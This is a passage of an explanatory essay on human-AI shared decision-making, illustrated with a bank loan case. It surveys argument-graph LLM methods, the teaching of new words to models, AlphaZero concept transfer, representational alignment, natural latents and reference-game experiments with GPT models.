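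*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) also proposes linking every claim to its source passage, so that people can spot claims the model made up. The paper sets out a research programme and leaves open whether inspecting and correcting a graph takes longer than working without one.

### What the graph does to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 statements, which covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam cases. They added a larger model, GPT-4o, for the medical set. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the two most capable models, using graphs with one layer of arguments.

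| Statements and model | Chain-of-thought | Graph, starting at the model's confidence | Graph, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The graph was about as accurate as chain-of-thought when the statement started at the model's own confidence. When it started at 0.5, so that the arguments alone determined the verdict, the graph was 5 to 11 points less accurate than chain-of-thought. Much of the graph's accuracy therefore came from a single number that a user can change but that no argument explains. If the bank started "approve" at the system's own confidence, the decision would again depend partly on the system's unexplained recommendation.

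These models are old now, but using a newer one didn't help. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict outcomes, such as which side won a debate or a Supreme Court case, on six collections of debates and discussions. Direct answers were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the argumentative language model with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

The paper's own method did better, at 78.4%. It writes arguments from the standpoint of each person who spoke in the debate, instead of a generic case for and against. But it too starts from a direct verdict, which comes from a separate model built to score answers. That model alone scored 77.0%, so the arguments added only 1.4 percentage points. On this evidence, people's ability to inspect and correct a graph is a better reason to use one than higher accuracy.

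### Correcting one case or the general rule

The bank error concerns one applicant. The officer may also think that 0.7 is too high for late payments in general. Correcting it in this graph won't help the next applicant, because an argumentative language model writes a new graph for every case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) distinguishes local contesting, which corrects a single case, from global contesting, where a correction carries over to later cases.

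In the ArgEval system, a language model reads the relevant policy documents once and writes a general graph of arguments for each option. Each argument has a formal condition that determines when it applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the facts. A program then drops the arguments whose conditions fail and computes the strengths of the rest.

The researchers tried this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model worked from four clinical guidelines, and the test covered nine treatments and 360 invented patients. The reference answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed and helped to write. For example, one objection to a treatment applied only if the tumour involved a critical area of the brain or the patient scored below 50 on a standard scale of daily functioning.

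For one elderly patient, ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, above a chemotherapy drug. The radiotherapy graph contained two correct objections that a lower dose usually suits elderly patients better, but four supporting arguments outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the strengths of the objections and lowered those of the supporting arguments. The surgery graph also contained the right objections, but the model hadn't recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of the facts it had to extract.

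These edits, all prompted by one patient, raised the share of recommendations that matched the reference answers from 80.1% to 87.8% across the whole set. The same language model scored just under 87.8% when the researchers simply asked it about each patient and treatment, so the corrected graphs did about as well with a small fraction of the computation. The researchers deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling performance for this demonstration. Across all versions, the match rate ranged from 44% to 88%, depending on the model and settings.

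A bad edit to a general graph affects every case that uses the graph, just as a good edit does. The officer should be able to add the bank error to this applicant's graph herself. Changing the 0.7 for all applicants changes lending policy, so someone with authority over that policy should approve the change, preferably after rerunning some past loans to see which decisions would change.

### Whether an edit can reach the verdict someone wants

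Editing a graph is of little use if the edits have no effect on the result or move it in the wrong direction. Freedman and colleagues proved that edits can't move the result in the wrong direction under DF-QuAD if every claim has exactly one path to the decision. Adding or strengthening a claim then never lowers the decision's strength if the claim favours the decision, and never raises it if the claim opposes the decision. A claim favours the decision if its path contains an even number of attacks, so the bank error, which attacks an attacker, favours it.

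The edit may still have no effect. If the late payments had a strength of 1, adding another objection to the loan would change nothing, because combined attack can't exceed 1. The proof also doesn't cover a claim that affects the decision through several paths. For instance, dependence on one slow-paying customer partly excuses the late payments but is itself a reason not to lend. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that strengthening a claim a little can sometimes help while strengthening it further does harm.

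The verdicts a person can reach depend on what they may edit. Suppose the late payments have a strength of 1, there is no bank error, and the officer may change only the strength of the contract. Even if she sets it to 1, support and attack cancel out and "approve" stays at 0.5, which isn't enough for approval.

Kampik and colleagues proved some general results of this kind for decisions that depend on which of two claims ends up stronger, such as "accept" and "reject" for a credit application. Edits cannot change the two claims' order of strength if no editable claim has a path to either of them. Edits also cannot reverse the order if the two claims have the same supporters and attackers and neither is editable. Any order is possible if both are editable and nothing supports or attacks them.

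Many graphs fall between these cases, so the researchers wrote a program that searches for a sufficient edit. It succeeded on 0 to 3% of random graphs with four or five layers when it could edit only the bottom layer, on 24 to 87% when it could edit the middle layers, and on 99 to 100% when it could edit everything. A failed search doesn't prove that no edit would work, since the program can get stuck.

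There is a more complete answer for edits that change how relevant one claim is to another. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, represent this relevance as a weight between 0 and 1 on each link and keep the base strengths fixed. They proved that, in graphs without loops, changing the weights can give a claim any strength between a minimum and a maximum, both of which a program can compute. "Approve" reaches its maximum, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88, when the supporters count fully and the late payments don't count at all. It reaches its minimum, 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15, in the opposite case. The two sides can therefore reach either verdict by arguing only about relevance, but they can't raise the strength of "Approve" to 0.9.

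Being able to change a verdict doesn't make it correct. Someone allowed to edit the whole argument can get any verdict they like, and a program that finds the smallest edit that would change the verdict also shows them which number to adjust. A bank could let the officer add any claim she attaches evidence to, but require a second person's agreement before she changes the strength of an existing claim.

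### Where the base strengths come from

Before the officer added the bank error, "approve" stood at 0.53. If the late payments had started at 0.77 instead of 0.7, "approve" would have stood at 0.495 and the bank would have declined. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 0.7 over 0.77, so the source of these numbers is probably the most serious problem with the method.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses argument graphs to label an organisation's data. It acknowledges that the framework sets the range of the base strengths but not their values. In its implementation, the AI agent that writes an argument also scores it, and the scores in the worked example don't come from a rating study. The paper suggests that a separate model could do the scoring, which would at least stop an agent from scoring its own arguments but wouldn't make the scores accurate.

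*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compared asking a model for its confidence with several more elaborate methods. Dejl, Williams and Toni report that asking worked best.

Another approach is to learn the strengths from known outcomes. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) start every statement at 0.5 and train a scoring model to make the computed verdicts match the correct answers as closely as possible. On two datasets, this beat other methods based on argument graphs and was competitive with models that answer directly. A bank could train such a model on its records of repaid and defaulted loans. But correct verdicts don't guarantee that each strength is right, because an overrated supporting statement and an overrated attacking one can cancel out.

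The same system returns "uncertain" when the final strength is close to the middle. That seems right for a strength of 0.53, and the officer would then know to look for more evidence, such as the bank's own processing error.

Splitting a strength into its parts also helps. In one version of their method, Han and colleagues score whether an argument is valid separately from whether it is relevant to the claim it is linked to. The contract's strength of 0.4 combines both judgments, and a signed copy would settle only whether the argument is valid.

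### Whether the rule changes the verdict

DF-QuAD is one of several rules, and using another can reverse the decision. Suppose the late payments have a strength of 0.8 and there is no bank error. DF-QuAD gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48, so the bank declines. A rule called quadratic energy adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers', which gives *E* = 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2. When *E* is positive, the claim's strength moves from its starting value, here 0.5, a fraction *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²) of the way to 1. The result is 0.519, so the bank approves. The results differ because DF-QuAD combines the two supporters into 0.76, while quadratic energy adds them to get 1.

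Freedman and colleagues compared the two rules in 2024 and found similar accuracy, with DF-QuAD slightly ahead. This is limited evidence that the choice of rule matters little, because their graphs had at most one supporter and one attacker for each claim. With a single layer and a neutral starting score, the verdict under either rule depends only on which of the two arguments is stronger, so both rules must give the same verdict.

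Other rules behave more strangely. The one in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* gives a final strength of 0.5 to a claim with a base strength of 0 and no supporters or attackers. ArgLLM-App lets users choose among three rules, and researchers are still proposing new ones, as in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026). The bank should pick its rule before it looks at any applicant, so that nobody can choose a rule to get the answer they want. It can run a second rule as a check and treat a case as close if the two give different answers.

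### Winning by number

Suppose there is no contract, and someone enters the reserves twice, once as "good cash reserves" and once as "enough cash for six months", each with a strength of 0.6. DF-QuAD combines them into 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Repeating the point therefore raises "approve" from 0.45 to 0.57, a larger increase than the real contract produced.

Weak arguments can also win if there are enough of them. Under DF-QuAD, six supporting arguments with a strength of 0.2 each outweigh the late-payments argument, which has a strength of 0.7, and under quadratic energy four are enough. This happened in practice with the four arguments for high-dose radiotherapy that outweighed two correct objections. A language model can write dozens of plausible arguments, and systems that pool arguments from several models, as *MArgE* (2025) does, probably produce more that overlap.

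One remedy is to limit the number of arguments. ArgLLM-App generates the same number of supporting and attacking arguments for each claim, up to four of each, though users can add more afterwards. Han and colleagues allow each speaker one argument in the first layer. Equal numbers can also distort a case if one side has five good reasons and the other has only one.

Training can make a model give paraphrases similar scores, as Freedman and colleagues do in their 2026 system, but two paraphrases with the same score still count twice unless someone merges them or attacks the duplicate. If the officer adds "this repeats the point about reserves" with a strength of 1, the duplicate falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 and "approve" returns to 0.45. But she has to notice the repetition first, which gets harder as the graph grows.

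## Naming concepts that only one side has

An argument graph can only weigh claims that someone has put into words. Suppose the AI system has learned from thousands of past loans to recognise a pattern in how businesses time their payments that often precedes a default. Bankers have no word for this pattern, so the system records it on the loan page under the nearest term, "late payments". When the officer shows that the bank caused some of the late payments, the strength of that entry falls, although the pattern is as clear as before. The system may also have no category for something the officer recognises, such as a certain vagueness in owners who are about to lose a supplier.

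### Translating or coining

One way to deal with this is to translate the system's concepts into ones people already have, which fits Kambhampati and colleagues' case for familiar symbols. This can work well. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and the concepts of human players.

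The alternative is to coin new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017, OpenAI described a single unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Because the word is familiar, readers may assume the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new label would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has worked out. Calling the timing pattern "late payments" has the same drawback, because the officer will think she already knows what the label covers.

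Hewitt and colleagues think existing words may be able to describe any concept, but that the description would often be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Useful words also have the right amount of detail. A full list of a network's calculations is too detailed to reason with, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general to help anyone control the system or decide when to trust it.

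Others expect the problem to disappear as models improve and their concepts converge with human ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people but will widen as machines overtake them. AlphaZero provides some evidence for both views. It developed many human concepts, and a later study suggests that it also developed some that are absent from human games.

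The position paper hardly discusses a drawback of coined words. A manager who reads the loan file next year won't know them, and neither will the applicant. The bank should probably coin a term only for a pattern that takes a paragraph to describe and comes up in many applications. It can describe rarer patterns in full in the notes.

### Teaching a model a new word

Coining a word is easy, but both sides then have to learn it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach one to a language model. Such a model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. The method finds an embedding for a new word in three steps and then checks what the model has learned in two more:

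1. The researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
2. They take 700 questions and add "Give me a … answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. They pair each question with a response that shows the intended concept and an ordinary response that doesn't. Three samples per question make 2,100 training examples.
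3. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the first response more probable and the second less so. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.
4. The researchers ask the model what the word means. They either request synonyms or put twelve open questions to it, and a second model condenses the answers into one description.
5. They put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measure whether the responses change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

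The training examples never describe the concept, so it isn't obvious that the fourth step should work. The researchers tried it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, with seven simple concepts. They measured how far each prompt closed the gap between the model's ordinary responses and the training responses. For example, ordinary responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the "single sentence" training responses averaged 1.2, so a prompt that closes 98% of the gap produces responses of about two sentences.

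| Concept | New word | Model's full description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean the responses showed the concept more strongly than the training examples did. The new word worked well for everything except long text. The full descriptions were nearly as effective on average, though the one for "like" mostly failed.

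Gemma suggested some strange synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that produces single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect from their meaning. This is awkward for a shared representation, because an ordinary English word on the loan page could influence the system in a way that the officer can't guess by reading it.

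Other odd synonyms may simply reflect where the embeddings started. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model gave "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". For the one trained on "like", it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both embeddings had started at "single". These synonyms also had little effect on the responses.

Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, not whether a person would understand it. The description of the "wrong answers" word scored 127%, but it instructs the model to reply with, for example, a randomly chosen word or a string of characters. A reader would expect gibberish and might never realise that the word stands for incorrect answers. Before the bank adopts a description, it should have a loan officer use it to predict how the system will treat a few files, then compare those predictions with what the system does.

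People already had names for all seven concepts, so these results are weak evidence about concepts that only a machine has. The closest test used a word for responses that Gemini, a stronger model, rates as more probable than a reference response. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short responses and responses with many numbers, however, five examples worked at least as well as a new word. Gemini-2.5-Pro also learned new words fairly well from ten examples in the prompt, which Gemma could not do. An officer who works with a current model may therefore be able to teach it her sense of "vague about a supplier" by pasting in some past cases, without training it.

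The other limitation matters more for joint decisions. In these experiments the model could read the new word but never write it, because the researchers left it out of the words the model could produce. So the system could respond to the officer's term but couldn't write it on the page.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Teaching a machine's concept to people is harder, because someone has to find the concept first. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess system for concepts absent from human play and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

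AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. The search therefore yields a preferred continuation and several inferior ones for every position. The network represents each position along the way as a long list of numbers, *z*. For each concept, the researchers looked for another list, *v*, that satisfies

*v* · *z* (preferred continuation) ≥ *v* · *z* (inferior continuation)

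at every step, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. No human label enters the calculation. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves, since these should involve ideas that it learned late.

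Most of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

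The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The filter measures novelty indirectly, because it compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster may know an idea that hardly ever appears in human games.

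All four grandmasters had won world championship titles. The experiment had three phases:

1. Each player solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept.
2. Each player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's continuations. Nobody named or explained the concepts.
3. Each player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

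| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6%, which doesn't match its own count of 7 out of 15.) Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of gains and losses across concepts implies at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests.

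The design doesn't rule out practice effects. The players couldn't succeed by remembering solutions, because the final puzzles were new and the researchers had split the puzzles at random. But every player saw AlphaZero's continuations for every concept, so nobody knows how much they would have improved just by solving a dozen difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have learned to look for strange moves, but reply that players at this level do so anyway. The researchers used training on random positions as a control for the machine pupil, but had no comparable control for the grandmasters. Showing each player AlphaZero's continuations for only half of the concepts would have provided one without more participants.

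Even if the players learned the concepts, nobody ended up with words for them. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that weakness makes it possible to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that normally loses. The player who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 puzzles correct to 2 of 4. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit that their description may miss much of it.

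People can apparently learn a concept from examples even when neither side can define it. If the bank wants its payment-timing pattern on the loan page, it could give the pattern an arbitrary name and attach a dozen past files that show it, along with a few similar files that don't. The officer could then learn to recognise the pattern and dispute whether a new applicant fits it.

### Measuring whether both sides group cases alike

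These methods require someone to suspect that a concept is missing. Comparing how the two sides group the same cases can reveal one that nobody has noticed. Representational alignment is the degree to which two minds or models judge the same things to be similar. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard way to measure it, which is to record how different each side finds every pair of items, put each side's results in a matrix, and calculate how strongly the two matrices correlate.

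Suppose the officer and the system each rate every pair among four past borrowers, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very different. The officer's ratings are above the diagonal of this table and the system's are below it.

| | Bakery | Garage | Printer | Florist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | – | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Garage | 4 | – | 4 | 1 |
| Printer | 1 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Florist | 4 | 1 | 4 | – |

The officer rates bakery–garage 1, bakery–printer 4 and bakery–florist 1, while the system rates them 4, 1 and 4. Both rate garage–printer 4, garage–florist 1 and printer–florist 4. The correlation between their ratings is therefore 1 for the three pairs without the bakery, but it is exactly 0 across all six pairs, which could wrongly suggest that the two sides have nothing in common.

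The bakery paid late because a large customer paid it late. The officer groups it with the sound businesses, while the system groups it with the printer, which paid late because of poor management. The officer is using a distinction that the system lacks, and the matrix shows where to look for it before anyone has named it. If the system learned the distinction and changed its three bakery ratings to 2, 3 and 2, the correlation would rise to 0.90.

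The result depends heavily on which cases one includes. It can also depend on whether one asks the system for its ratings or calculates them from distances between its internal representations.

Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which models that were better at recognising objects often agreed less with human judgements of similarity. If a bank replaces its system with a more accurate one, the officer may therefore understand the new one less well.

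*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters when a machine teaches people. Each of the 480 participants saw a grid of items that belonged to hidden categories. A simple program acted as the teacher and revealed one labelled example from each category, and the participant then labelled the rest. In some conditions the items were blank cells identified only by position, and in others they were stick-figure dinosaurs that varied in features such as neck length. The researchers reduced alignment by shuffling the teacher's copy of the grid, so that it chose examples that suited its own arrangement but not the participant's.

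Participants generally did better with more closely aligned teachers. A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of only 0.3 produced about the same results as one with an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8. However, all the teachers in the human experiment were accurate. The researchers simulated errors afterwards by randomly changing some of the correct answers and re-marking the participants' responses. The comparison therefore does not account for what people might do if they noticed that a teacher was unreliable, such as ignoring it.

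The pattern was also less clear when each category filled a column of the grid instead of a quarter of it. For blank cells in columns, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59 but not statistically significant, and the most closely aligned teachers weren't clearly the best. Sucholutsky and colleagues think people don't expect categories to form columns. The teacher assumed that participants would give each item the label of the nearest example, but several apparently looked for other patterns. So even a teacher who sees the items exactly as a pupil does can be wrong about how the pupil reasons from them.

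It seems better for the bank to keep the more accurate system, and have it choose examples and explanations that fit the officer's way of grouping businesses, than to switch to a less accurate system that groups them as she does. The experiment measured how well people learn from examples, but a lending decision also has to be right. A system that groups every business as she does will probably share her blind spots.

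### Whether translation is possible in principle

All of this assumes that one side's concepts have a counterpart on the other side, or could acquire one, which isn't guaranteed. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. But Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a translation must exist.

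They consider two agents that each explain what they observe with latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers but can't observe directly. In the loan case, let *X*₁ be a business's payment record for the first half of the year and *X*₂ its record for the second half. The officer explains both with a latent variable Λ, which she calls "reliability", and the system uses some latent variable of its own. The theorem involves three conditions:

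1. **Agreement on observables.** Both sides give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
2. **Mediation.** Each side's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two records. For someone who knows it, the first record gives no further help in predicting the second: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
3. **Redundancy.** Either record alone is enough to determine the latent variable: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

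A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. When the first two conditions hold for both sides, the officer's variable is guaranteed to be computable from whatever variable the system uses if and only if hers is a natural latent. If the system's variable is also a natural latent, each can be computed from the other, so they carry the same information under different names.

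The proof starts from redundancy, which means that both records contain the value of the officer's variable. Mediation means that anything the two records share must pass through the system's variable, so the system's variable determines hers. For the converse, suppose the system uses the first record as its latent variable. This trivially satisfies mediation, so her variable must be computable from the first record alone. The same argument applies to the second record, which establishes redundancy.

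The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The more common side is nearly always the same in both. On average, knowing the second result leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

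Loan files are much messier than coin flips. A small business may have only a dozen invoices in each half of the year. An estimate from *n* observations has an error of roughly 1/√*n*, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 flips but nearly 0.3 for twelve invoices, so reliability estimates from the two halves will often differ. Mediation also fails if one slow-paying customer delays the business's payments in both halves and "reliability" doesn't cover this. The experiments on small causal networks found that people often treat variables as related even when the model's structure implies independence, so their concepts may not satisfy mediation even where it is possible.

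The theorem requires the officer and the system to agree only on observables, which here are the two records in question. They disagree about whether the business will repay the contract, but they could still have translatable concepts of payment behaviour.

Redundancy excludes more of what matters in a decision. The officer knows about the contract from one conversation, and nothing else in the file would let anyone infer it. Some pairs of observations have no informative natural latent, even approximately. A translation may still be possible in such cases, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every way the system might represent the world. Even a guaranteed translation may be hard to find because, as Wentworth and Lorell note, the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

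The redundancy condition suggests an easy check for a term such as "well managed". The officer can rate twenty past borrowers using only their records from the first half of a year, then rate them again a few weeks later using only the second half. If the ratings differ widely, she has no general reason to expect the system to have a matching concept, and she should define the term with example cases before putting it on the page.

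## Testing in conversation whether both sides mean the same thing

The officer and the system can write "stable income" on the loan page, agree on a definition and attach example files, yet still disagree about whether the next applicant has it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used a task called a reference game to study how two people discover such differences. One partner, the director, describes one of a set of figures that have no obvious names, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. Many studies use tangrams, abstract silhouettes made of simple geometric shapes.

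The partners play several rounds with the same figures. A director may need a whole sentence to describe a figure at first, but "the dinosaur" is enough once the matcher has accepted the comparison. Psychologists call such a name a conceptual pact, and it may mean nothing to a third person. Over the rounds, human pairs use fewer words and become more accurate. In a set of tangram games that *TRACE* (2026) cites, they chose the right figure 78% of the time in the first round and 96% in the sixth. A wrong choice also reveals a misunderstanding that would stay hidden if the matcher only had to say "got it" and did so out of politeness.

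### People paired with AI

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing ten tangrams to each other. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks, and after every turn both partners saw whether the listener had chosen the right figure. The AI partner was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. The first experiment used data from 109 people, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

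| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The mixed pairs improved, but after five blocks they were still less accurate than pairs of people were in their first block. People mostly described the figures by analogy, for example as an ice skater, while the copies of GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles. When GPT-5 directed a person, it did not repeat more of a description that had worked the last time, as other directors did.

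The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. In this second experiment, with 142 people, the mixed pairs were as brief as human pairs and somewhat more accurate than in the first experiment. They were still much less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words from earlier descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to start with similar ways of seeing the figures, as two copies of one model do. Despite the mixed pairs' difficulties, 59% of the people who played with the newly prompted GPT-5 took it for a person.

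In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets, which are harder to name by analogy. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process images as well as text.) The director described twelve baskets in order, and the matcher could ask questions. The partners kept their roles for four rounds. The study covered 89 pairs, and the AI partner was GPT-5.2.

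Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% but fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and didn't improve, although these pairs wrote the most.

Part of the fall occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. It also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. The researchers had switched off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly, which may have contributed. Without reasoning, two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds. With reasoning on, they scored between 92% and 100% in the last round. The researchers ran each of these variants at most twice, and never with people.

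Pairs of AI systems improved in one of the two studies and got worse in the other. Members of both teams investigated this difference in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), using 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. This time the models could also see the images from earlier rounds, and accuracy stayed high. But they became brief only when explicitly prompted to shorten their descriptions. With a general instruction to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round, and the explicit instruction cut this by three quarters. A bank should therefore probably give its system a specific rule, such as "use 'stable income' only as the page defines it", rather than just ask it to use terms consistently.

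### Why matching words prove little

Shared wording does not necessarily indicate shared meaning. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shared wording comes from a shared history by comparing real pairs of speakers with artificial ones. Each artificial pair combines descriptions of the same tangram from two different games, at a similar stage of each, as if the speakers had been partners. If a shared history produces the shared wording, that wording should largely disappear in the artificial pairs.

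Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared by both partners were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in pairs who hadn't played together. Among copies of GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording whether or not the two had played together, because their descriptions were so long and so similar in style that they could hardly avoid overlapping.

People also pick up an AI system's wording. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites a study in which users drifted towards the vocabulary and style of language models about as much as people do towards each other in written conversation. After a few weeks, the officer and the system may both write "stable income" in the same places only because she has adopted its phrase.

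### Seeing what the other side did

Actions are better evidence that both sides mean the same thing. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. A "helper" could see the target pattern of four pieces, and a "worker" had to build it from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Half of the helpers could see the worker's board, and the other half had to rely on messages. People and GPT-4.1 each played both roles, in different games.

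Human-AI pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the board, but they didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition. In earlier studies of two people, partners who couldn't see the board made up for it by asking and confirming more. The human-AI pairs instead asked for clarification less often and made fewer corrections. In one game, a person asked "is that right?" and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board, then moved on to the next piece. It also didn't retain corrections. One person told it to rotate a piece and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle.

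Some people adopted GPT-4.1's convention of referring to pieces by identification number, although they then had to remember or look up which number meant which piece. The lines of a loan page could also be numbered, with the text beside each number so that nobody has to remember which line it means.

Their follow-up, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), examined what the AI should say when its partner can't see its actions. The researchers showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle games and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece. With the original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt when they knew the choice was wrong. With these changes, people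 accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

In real use, there is no record of which of the system's choices are wrong. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty to decide where it should express doubt, those expressions could do more harm than good. The officer should therefore ask the system to state exactly what it has entered. She can spot a mistake more easily in "I've entered 4,000 a month for two years, starting in March" than in "I've added the contract."

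### Whether newer models do better

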